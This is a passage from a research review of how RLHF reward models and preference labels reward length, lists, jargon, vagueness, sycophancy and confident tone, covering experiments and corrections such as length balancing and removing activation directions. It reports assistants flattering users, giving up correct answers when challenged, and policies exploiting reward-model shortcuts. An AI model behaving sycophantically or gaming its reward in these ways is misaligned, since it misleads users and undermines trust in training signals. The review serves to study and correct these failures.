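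Good responses are often longer. A definition of helpfulness can't change that, and it shouldn't tell annotators to reject responses for being long. Developers who already suspect that length is a shortcut can find or write pairs in which a short correct response beats a long incorrect one. Ties can weaken even shortcuts nobody has thought of, if the tied responses happen to differ in those respects. Lamparth and colleagues warn that reducing one shortcut can still make a policy rely on another.

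The summary suggests letting annotators declare two responses equally good. Collecting these ties might be easy. According to the summary, some companies already seem to collect them but leave those pairs out of training. Bai and colleagues similarly dropped the weakest preferences from HH-RLHF.

But an annotator needs a standard of quality to recognise a tie. In reply to a reader's comment, the researchers accept that tie training can't go beyond the best judgement available, so if careful checking is the most reliable guide to quality, ties can reduce a model's reliance on what looks good at a glance, but not on what fools a careful checker. The results could be worse when annotators apply their own criteria. For example, an annotator who likes detail might declare a long response with a factual error and a short correct one equally helpful. Training on that tie would teach the model that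 extra length makes up for the error.

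## Length, the most studied shortcut

Researchers can check whether longer responses score higher by comparing word counts with scores, but judging whether they should is much harder, because the extra words may be what the user wanted. Several early papers on RLHF mentioned that trained policies wrote longer responses, but mostly dismissed this as a quirk of the reinforcement learning algorithm. In October 2023, Singhal and colleagues set out to measure how much of RLHF's apparent success came from length.

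### Longer responses, higher scores

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models and policies on three helpfulness datasets. Only WebGPT has labels from human annotators, contractors who compared answers to questions. In a dataset of technical answers from Stack Exchange, the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. In RLCD, a language model wrote the preferred and rejected responses under different instructions, such as an added request for unhelpful output, and no one compared them.

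| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process. The correlations are calculated across eight responses to the same prompt, so they can't arise merely because some prompts call for longer answers and also attract higher scores.

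For the last row, the researchers sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after RLHF within each band. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length. The 0.02 is unreliable because responses grew so much during training that few from before and after fell into the same band. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15% of the gain was not due to length. The 53% for Stack Exchange may be too high, because its responses were already close to the length limit and the policy could not gain much by extending them.

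The gains counted as "due to length" also include more than padding. If a policy learns to add a relevant fact, its response moves into a longer band and the method attributes the gain to length. One WebGPT question asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. Before RLHF, the policy picked paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly picked iron and aluminium nails, then discussed all the other options. Another question asked why adults don't roll out of bed. The answer before RLHF was one sentence about muscle memory, while the later one was a long paragraph that attributed it mostly to "choice and comfort".

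### A reward that only measures length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores what a response says:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT, so a response of 78 tokens earns 0.5 and one of 156 earns 1. The researchers compared the resulting policies with the starting policy on 500 prompts per dataset, using simulated judges based on OpenAI's models.

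| Win rate against the starting policy (average length in tokens) | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| RLHF with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight responses from the starting policy | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The formula did about as well as a reward model fitted to tens of thousands of labels. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may favour length themselves, which could explain the result. A later paper, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), makes this a serious concern. Its AI judges ranked several answers to the same medical question, and an answer twice as long placed 1.31 ranks higher on average.

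But the judges can't have gone by length alone. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight ordinary responses did no better than the starting policy, although those picks were longer than the responses from the policy trained on the formula. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference. It discourages repetitive filler, which would take the policy far from the model it started from, so the policy may learn to write more by describing things more fully. When they removed the penalty, responses on WebGPT and RLCD became much longer and their win rates fell to 53% and 51%. Training on a pure length reward can therefore improve more than length, so the near-tie is weaker evidence against the learned reward than it first appears. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with human judges.

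### How far the labels are to blame

Two of the study's experiments suggest that the increase in length comes from the data rather than the training method. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness labels, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and RLHF did not make responses longer. A refusal is often both short and harmless. So the Bradley–Terry loss and the reinforcement learning algorithm do not lengthen responses under every set of labels.

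In the other experiment, the researchers discarded pairs from the helpfulness data until longer and shorter responses won equally often at every size of length difference. The correlation between length and score dropped from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack Exchange, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. One possible reason for the small drop on RLCD is that balancing doesn't necessarily remove the core–spurious correlation that Moya and colleagues described.

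WebGPT's result is still odd, because it produced the strongest correlation even though the longer response won only 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, meaning that the model had learned little from them. The longer response had usually won in the pairs the model confidently ranked correctly, and the shorter one had usually won in the pairs it confidently ranked incorrectly. The researchers suggest that a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the winner, has an outsized influence on training.

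Their follow-up is some evidence against this. They retrained on about half the data, keeping pairs with low confidence, and the correlation on WebGPT was still 0.67. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than one with 7 billion, so a lack of capacity doesn't seem to be the main problem either. DPO also lengthened responses on all three datasets.

None of this shows that leaving helpfulness undefined causes the length shortcut. WebGPT's contractors had five criteria in order of priority, including one about irrelevant material, and their dataset had the strongest correlation. RLCD had no annotators to use a definition. OpenAssistant's volunteers had instructions not to rank by length, yet the longer reply won in 66% of the test pairs that *ODIN* (2024) took from that dataset. Length still predicted preferences when annotators had explicit criteria, though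 better replies may have been longer, and the contractors and volunteers might have favoured length even more without instructions.

Many preference datasets and reward models favor longer responses. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between length and score in a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, examined 14 common preference datasets and found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones. They also had ten reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed GPT-4 responses to each prompt. All ten gave the detailed responses the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest.

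People, too, tend to rate longer responses higher. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings. The comparison held the prompt and the model that wrote the response fixed. The survey of what participants valued had not asked about length.

### When longer is better

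Hu and colleagues argue that judges prefer longer responses mainly because they usually contain more information, and that length itself has little effect. They divide a response's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in it. To separate information from length, they joined three copies of GPT-4's response, which tripled its length without adding information. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the original more often than not. Responses filled with broad, unrelated details lost by a wide margin.

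When GPT-4 wrote to a word limit, longer responses won more often, but only up to a point:

| Average length (words) | Win rate against GPT-4's ordinary responses (364 words) |
|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 67.0% |

Human judges, like GPT-4, tended to prefer more detailed responses. Twenty-five people with expertise in language models chose GPT-4's detailed responses over its ordinary ones 61.6% of the time, and its concise responses over its ordinary ones 10.8% of the time. As a judge, GPT-4 chose the detailed responses 65.8% of the time and the concise ones 16.0% of the time.

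The pasting test shows that GPT-4 doesn't prefer responses made longer by crude repetition. It doesn't show this for reward models, because Hu and colleagues tested those only on concise, ordinary and detailed responses. More information also doesn't always make a response more helpful. When a prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 favoured an answer of more than 575 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

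How much detail helps depends on the request. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) think that a request to explain something "like I'm five" calls for a fuller answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy calls for a direct one. They also found that length was more strongly linked to people's votes in some Reddit forums than in others. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* likewise found that length counted for more when the prompt was long or the conversation was about a controversial topic.

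In some settings, people also choose longer responses that are no better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than rejected ones, even when they did not improve on the qualities that matter for patient safety.

Preference data often can't distinguish the two cases. On the legal documents that Yang and colleagues used, a reward model that always picked the longer one would have matched the intended ranking in 99.3% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did.

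### Corrections for length

The simplest corrections change the reinforcement learning. Singhal and colleagues tried four of them and used simulated judges to compare the results with those of ordinary RLHF. Rescaling the reward during training worked best on WebGPT, where it cut the average response from 230 tokens to 128 and still won 49% of comparisons. It won only 46% on Stack Exchange and 41% on RLCD. Tripling the strength of the KL penalty did worse than ordinary RLHF on all three datasets. Leaving overlong responses out of training did reasonably well on WebGPT but failed on the other two. An explicit penalty for length stopped the reward from rising at all on WebGPT and Stack Exchange. Every policy that trained successfully still wrote longer responses than the starting policy. The simulated judges may favor longer responses, which could make all these corrections look worse than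 they are.

Balancing the data by length had a larger effect, though not a reliable one. The policy trained on length-balanced Stack Exchange data wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting policy, and beat ordinary RLHF in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the policy trained on balanced data lost to ordinary RLHF. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data predicted only 52.6% of the labels correctly, barely better than chance.

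A technique that doesn't target length directly did less damage. It adds pairs in which a rejected response to the right prompt is labeled better than a good response to some other prompt, to teach the reward model about relevance. The correlation between reward and length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, with no loss of accuracy on any dataset, but the resulting policies beat ordinary RLHF only on Stack Exchange.

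*ODIN* describes a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for everything else. During training, their sum has to predict the label. One term in the loss pushes the first output to correlate with length and the second not to, and another discourages the two from relying on the same internal features. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the other. On OpenAssistant data, this method reduced a rank correlation between length and score from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. In a small study with 60 prompts per comparison, eight students preferred policies trained this way to ones trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty. The policies compared gave responses of similar average length.

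A score can depend on length even when its overall correlation with length is near zero, for example if the score peaks at medium length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found a similar pattern with ODIN, which mainly moved selections from very long responses to medium ones rather than short ones.

Bu and colleagues object that such corrections go too far and suppress length even where people want it. Their alternative keeps the length score but adds a component that reads the prompt and decides how much length should count. They compared the methods on WebGPT, separating pairs in which the longer response won from pairs in which the shorter one did. The last column here is the simple average of the two groups:

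| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Longer response won | Shorter response won | Both groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 58.2% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | 57.9% |
| Adjusted to the prompt | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 61.5% |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs won by the longer response "length-sensitive", but they did not check whether those prompts needed a long answer. The longer response may have won because it was correct. The overall accuracy also favours models that rely on length, because the longer response won in about 59% of the test pairs. If pairs won by the longer response and pairs won by the shorter one are weighted equally, balancing and ODIN lose almost no accuracy. The choice between these two accuracy figures depends on whether longer responses won because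 they were more helpful, which the labels don't record.

Adjusting to the prompt does better on both measures, but this advantage did not fully hold when Bu and colleagues repeated the test with two other underlying language models. The adjusted reward model was then slightly less accurate overall than the uncorrected one, though still better than the other corrections. On WebGPT, a policy trained with the adjusted reward model wrote 228 tokens on average, compared with 261 for one trained with the uncorrected model. GPT-4o preferred the adjusted policy's responses in 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected policy's in 28%, and the rest were ties.

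Other researchers create new examples. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate counterfactual pairs designed to separate content quality from verbosity.

### Reward models that penalise length

Developers of newer reward models have curated their training data to avoid a preference for long responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on grade-school maths problems, where a solution's length can change while its answer stays correct. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The reward models scored all three solutions.

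| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats incorrect one | Verbose correct solution beats incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model couldn't tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. It favoured verbose solutions almost entirely for their length, and looked accurate only because every verbose solution in this test was correct. The four newer models had the opposite bias, against verbose solutions. AllenAI's model scored an incorrect solution above a concise correct one in 19% of cases, and above a verbose correct one in 44%.

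A 477-word solution to a children's maths problem is arguably worse than a 171-word one, so a reward model can reasonably deduct something for length. But the deduction was often large enough to outweigh the correctness of the answer. Fein and colleagues plausibly blame overcorrection during training, though they did not compare versions of the same model trained with and without the curated data.

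On RewardBench 2, which has more varied prompts, the newer models' scores still correlated positively with length, at 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the older model. These figures pool responses to different prompts, so they may partly reflect prompts that call for long answers. Among 64 responses to the same everyday request, the newer models' correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.13. Singhal and colleagues found 0.55 to 0.72 with a similar measure in 2023, although on different prompts and responses.

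The two ways of measuring also give different results for corrections. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to adjust the scores of a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues found that this reduced the average size of the correlation with length from 0.32 to 0.04 across pooled responses. Among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-N selection chooses between, the average rose from 0.10 to 0.12.

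Fein and colleagues' own correction works inside the reward model. They compare its internal activations for verbose and concise correct solutions, take the average difference as the direction that represents verbosity, and remove the component along that direction before the model computes a score. On the maths test, AllenAI's model then ranked verbose correct solutions above incorrect ones 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and did no worse with concise correct solutions. The older model, which had seemed good at ranking verbose solutions, dropped to 46.6% on them.

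The gain was much smaller when the reward models selected from 64 ordinary attempts at each problem. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that increase came from the older model, and none of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. Ordinary attempts rarely differ in length as much as the rewritten solutions did, so the newer models' tendency to score verbose solutions lower seldom determined which attempt they selected.

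## Formatting, flattery, jargon, vagueness and confidence

A program can count the words in a response, but flattery and vagueness are harder to measure. Such features also rarely vary independently of others. An answer full of technical terms may come from a better model or respond to a harder question, so a high score doesn't show what the reward model rewarded. Researchers can isolate one feature by writing two versions of an answer that differ only in that feature and comparing their scores.

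In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

### Two versions of one answer

A counterfactual pair is two versions of a response, rewritten to differ mainly in one feature. In one example, a user asks about the health benefits of exercise. The plain answer is that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while in the jargon version it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and promotes "adipocyte lipolysis".

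Rewriting an answer also introduces other changes, such as smoother phrasing, that a reward model might respond to. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared only the two rewrites.

The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy they needed questions that expressed an opinion, so they generated ones such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness they used questions about research on language processing, which call for specific answers. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged four of the features. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because it took expertise, but they also knew what they were testing.

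Skew is how often a model gives the higher score to the version with the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model gives the higher score to the version most people rejected. Suppose that in ten jargon pairs, most people prefer the jargon version in two and the model scores it higher in five. The model's skew is 50%, compared with 20% for people. If the model's five pairs include both of the pairs where people preferred jargon, the model and people disagree on three pairs and miscalibration is 30%. If the five include neither, they disagree on seven and miscalibration is 70%. An ideal reward model would have zero miscalibration, so its skew would equal people's.

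### Where reward models and people differ

The researchers tested four open reward models, all trained on a preference dataset called Skywork. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

| Feature | How often reward models chose the version with it | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
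| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

The reward models chose jargon in slightly under half the pairs, whereas people clearly disliked it. Miscalibration on jargon was above 50%. Two unrelated sets of choices with these frequencies would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the models' choices about jargon did not predict people's.

The human votes on length and sycophancy are a poor standard for judging models. The researchers scored agreement as 100% for a unanimous vote and 67% for a two-to-one vote, so three people voting by coin toss would average about 75%. The annotators averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. No model could reliably match majority votes this close to chance, and the 40.6% miscalibration on sycophancy may largely reflect how noisy those votes are.

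Language models acting as judges chose flattery much more often, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picking the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time. Developers who replace human annotators with such judges could end up with labels that favor flattery when human labels would not.

### What the training labels explain

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

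They also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with choices on the counterfactual pairs. The average correlation across the five features was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's. They conclude that reward models turn slight regularities in the training data into much stronger preferences.

That conclusion fits some features better than others. On jargon, the models' rate of 47.5% is closer to the 54.4% in the training labels than to the 20.9% among people who judged the counterfactual pairs. The models may have learned how to treat jargon from the labels, though the evidence for this is only correlational. In ordinary data, technical terms often appear in expert answers to technical questions, while in a counterfactual pair they replace plain words that would have worked just as well.

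The labels don't explain the reward models' preference for vague answers. The correlation between vagueness and the preferred response was about the same in the training data as in people's choices on the counterfactual pairs, yet the reward models chose vague answers more often than people did. The models may have rewarded the layout of the vague answers. In the researchers' example, the vague answer is a series of labelled points, such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications", while the specific one is continuous prose. Nobody has traced the preference to the labels or to the base model, the pretrained language model from which developers build a reward model.

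A missing definition of helpfulness cannot fully explain any of these patterns, because the Skywork collection includes HelpSteer2, whose annotators worked from detailed guidelines.

### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response only. They trained each model further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

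Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Nearly all the gain in agreement came from vagueness and jargon:

| Feature | Change in how often models chose it (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% confidence interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
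| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The models already chose structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones slightly less often. Lowering both rates moved the models away from people's choices. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy, although both increases are within the margin of error.

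This kind of overcorrection follows from the method. The added pairs have the opposite bias, because the feature appears only in their losing responses. A reward model can fit those pairs by penalising every list, including lists that users asked for. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed after the correction. The researchers did not train a policy against the corrected models, so it is unclear how much the correction would change an assistant's writing.

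### Structure as artefact or preference

Reward models and people chose the same version in about 87% of the structure pairs. If human choices are the standard, a liking for lists is mostly correct. (The prompt that the researchers print for removing structure is actually the one for removing agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, but if they used it, the pairs did not test what they were meant to test.)

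Training on a preference that people really hold can still produce a bad assistant, because not everyone shares it. Most of Community Alignment's annotators preferred lists, for example, but some preferred prose. Optimisation can also exaggerate a majority preference, as it can with length. If people choose the structured answer 65.5% of the time, a policy at the DPO optimum with β = 0.1 would write it 99.8% of the time, assuming both kinds of answer were equally likely before training.

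Formatting is also easier to change than content. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took responses that contained a format such as bold text, removed only the format, and had reward models choose between the two versions. One open reward model, FsfairX, chose the bold version 95.5% of the time and the list version 68.5%. Another, ArmoRM, which scores several named qualities separately, chose the list version 50.5% of the time but the bold version 98%. The researchers also found cases in which bold text led GPT-4 to prefer the response with worse content.

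They then tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every example that contained bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. Then they added a small number of pairs that differed only in format, with the formatted version always preferred, and trained again.

| Share of added pairs | Chose the version with a list | Share of added pairs | Chose the version with bold text |
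|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | None | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 0.14% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 0.35% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 0.70% | 88.0% |

Adding at most about 500 pairs was enough to turn the reward model's indifference to lists into a clear preference. Because the experiment changed the labels themselves, it shows that labels can cause a format shortcut. But the conditions were close to ideal for creating one. The two responses in each added pair differed only in format, so the model could fit those pairs only by rewarding format, and no list lost in the rest of the data. Zhang and colleagues also made the test pairs the same way as the added ones. In an ordinary dataset, 500 such pairs would compete with thousands in which lists sometimes win and sometimes lose.

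The evidence suggests that formatting bias comes from both the labels and the model that developers start from. The reward model whose preference data contained no bold text still preferred bold text in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, slightly more than chance would easily explain. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the starting model for one set of policies, already used bold text and lists heavily. DPO increased its use of both, even when the scores came from the reward model trained without formatted examples.

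Stated criteria may help a little. Preferred and rejected responses differed less in format in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored four named qualities, than in datasets with only an overall judgement. In Arena, 18.5% of preferred responses and 15.8% of rejected ones contained exclamation marks, compared with 22.5% and 24.0% in UltraFeedback. The researchers suggest that the separate criteria account for this, but the datasets also differ in prompts, responses and annotators. Zephyr, a model trained on UltraFeedback with DPO, chose versions with exclamation marks 72% of the time, even though exclamation marks were slightly more common in UltraFeedback's rejected responses.

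Whether structured formatting is an artefact depends on the request, so it can't be determined from any published label. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, so a reward model should reward them there. The model is relying on a shortcut if it gives the same points to a list that breaks up an argument, or if it gives formatting enough points to outweigh a factual error.

### Agreeing with the user

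*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the first major study of sycophancy in preference data. It tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions after the user challenged its answer.

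To find out whether preference labels encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of the labels in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

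The researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from the same data. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. The reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates how much the model favors agreement, because the brief corrections gave no details and the sycophantic responses were the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time.

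Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and could not look anything up. The experiment therefore measured whether a persuasive falsehood could fool them, not whether people reward an assistant for agreeing with them. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise the field more broadly for not studying how people perceive responses that researchers call sycophantic.

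Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the policy gave more biased feedback and repeated more of users' mistakes. In best-of-N selection, choosing among more responses reduced some kinds of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues reduced it further by prefixing the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. They did not change the reward model's parameters or training labels, so the model evidently already had some of the information needed to prefer the truth, and stating the criterion led it to use that information.

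*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that the earlier evidence is mostly observational and doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the optimisation algorithm. According to a survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Shapira and Benade showed that the direction in which preference training pushes a model depends on the bias in the comparisons.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) later also found sycophancy in models before any preference training. The researchers tested 13 versions of open models, from the base model to the released assistant. They asked multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of each answer, with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model shifted towards the suggested answer, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than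 from an unreliable stranger. Part of the shift was priming, since a sentence that only mentioned option B as one of the choices had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

Giving in during a conversation had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. After post-training, every model gave them up more often than its base model had. The behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers and uses no preference labels. DPO then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, while in the OLMo 2 family it kept growing through the later stages. Yao and colleagues ran most of these tests on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and looked only at the first letter of the answer, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

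Sycophancy therefore has at least three sources. Base models defer to claims in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to back down, and some preference labels reward agreement. Defining helpfulness would address only the last, and perhaps not fully. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the choices Google's language model Gemma made when it judged responses by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still learned to reward it.

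### A penalty for hedging

The annotators in Hosking and colleagues' study gave higher scores to assertive responses. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models do the same on questions with known answers. They compared direct answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged incorrect one, and a direct incorrect one last.

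All five reward models failed this test. Hedging the correct answer reduced how often they scored it above an incorrect one by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 9.4 points for the older DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the four newer ones. The models also mostly scored confident wrong answers above hedged ones. On school maths, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher in fewer than 1% of cases.

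The labels are a plausible source of this shortcut, but the evidence doesn't establish that they cause it. Movva and colleagues found that HH-RLHF's labels penalise uncertainty, but their finding doesn't separate uncertainty from evasion. Three of the models that Fein and colleagues tested had different base models but the same Skywork training, and their penalties for hedging were similar, at 23.1, 27.1 and 30.6 points. The shared training data could explain this similarity, but the base models might also have had a common bias against hedging. Fein and colleagues didn't retrain any of the models on altered labels.

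### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues corrected this penalty the way they had corrected length, by removing a direction from the reward model's activations. For hedging, the direction p is the average difference between hedged answers and the same answers without hedging, scaled to length one. The researchers replaced each activation h, the list of numbers from which the model computes its score, with

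h′ = h − α (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how much of the activation lies along the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. Setting α = 1 removes all of it. For example, if the activation had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the hedging direction were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4).

The last step from activation to score is usually linear. In that case, removing the direction that represents hedging cancels a fixed deduction per unit of hedging, whatever the question. This suits hedging well, because the reward models penalised it almost regardless of whether the answer was right.

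After the correction, the average penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. Models still tended to prefer the direct version of the correct answer when they had ranked the plain answers correctly, but they now tended to prefer the hedged version when they had ranked them incorrectly, with two exceptions on school maths. The hedging had previously masked some of the models' uncertainty.

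The results of a related test depended more on the strength of the correction. The researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to answers and checked whether the reward model preferred high confidence when it could identify the correct answer. The full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, because it removed useful information contained in the second model's preference for confidence.

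Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after the hedging correction. But Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found in *UNMASK* that length, lists and headings help predict the right response in several parts of the benchmark, so a reward model could keep its score partly by relying on those features.

### Why this fails for sycophancy

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own. They then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt and measured how often the model preferred the wrong answer.

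| Reward model | Preferred the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% |

AllenAI's model gave in nearly twice as often as Skywork-Llama-8B, though both started from Llama 3.1 8B. Differences in training must account for much of that gap, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the rest of the training method.

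The researchers again removed a direction, this time the one that separates agreement with the user from disagreement. On a broad set of reasoning tasks, AllenAI's model then accepted wrong suggestions only slightly less often, 52.4% of the time, down from 55.4%. But on questions it had got wrong by itself, it accepted the user's correct answer 19.6% of the time, down from 78.0%. On school maths, it accepted wrong suggestions more often than before.

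A fixed deduction for agreement penalizes agreeing with a user who is right as much as agreeing with one who is wrong. The researchers looked for a direction that would separate the two cases and found little evidence of one. A linear classifier reached an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.81 to 1.00 for detecting hedging. Removing one direction made hedging almost undetectable, with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.56.

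Removing a single direction did not return the reward models to the correct answers they gave without the user's suggestion, so that direction did not contain the suggestion's whole effect. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) offer a possible reason in *Gotta Catch them all*. They found that three kinds of sycophancy in a language model produced outputs that looked alike but had distinct internal representations. They did not study reward models, so the same may not hold there.

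Removing a reward model's preference for agreement entirely would also do harm, because the model would then ignore users who correct a real mistake. The value of agreement depends on whether the user is right, whereas formatting and hedging can have the same small value across many answers.

### Answer order and familiar styles

Fein and colleagues also found a pattern with no clear link to anything annotators wanted. When a prompt lists several possible answers, a reward model's accuracy depends on where the correct one appears. With the options written out in a sentence, DeBERTa did better when the correct answer came last, and the newer models generally did better when it came first. The gap for Skywork-Llama-8B was 24.3 points on school maths and zero on the broad reasoning tasks. Removing the directions that represent position reduced the effect for some models and left others almost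 unchanged. No experiment has traced the effect to labels or to base models.

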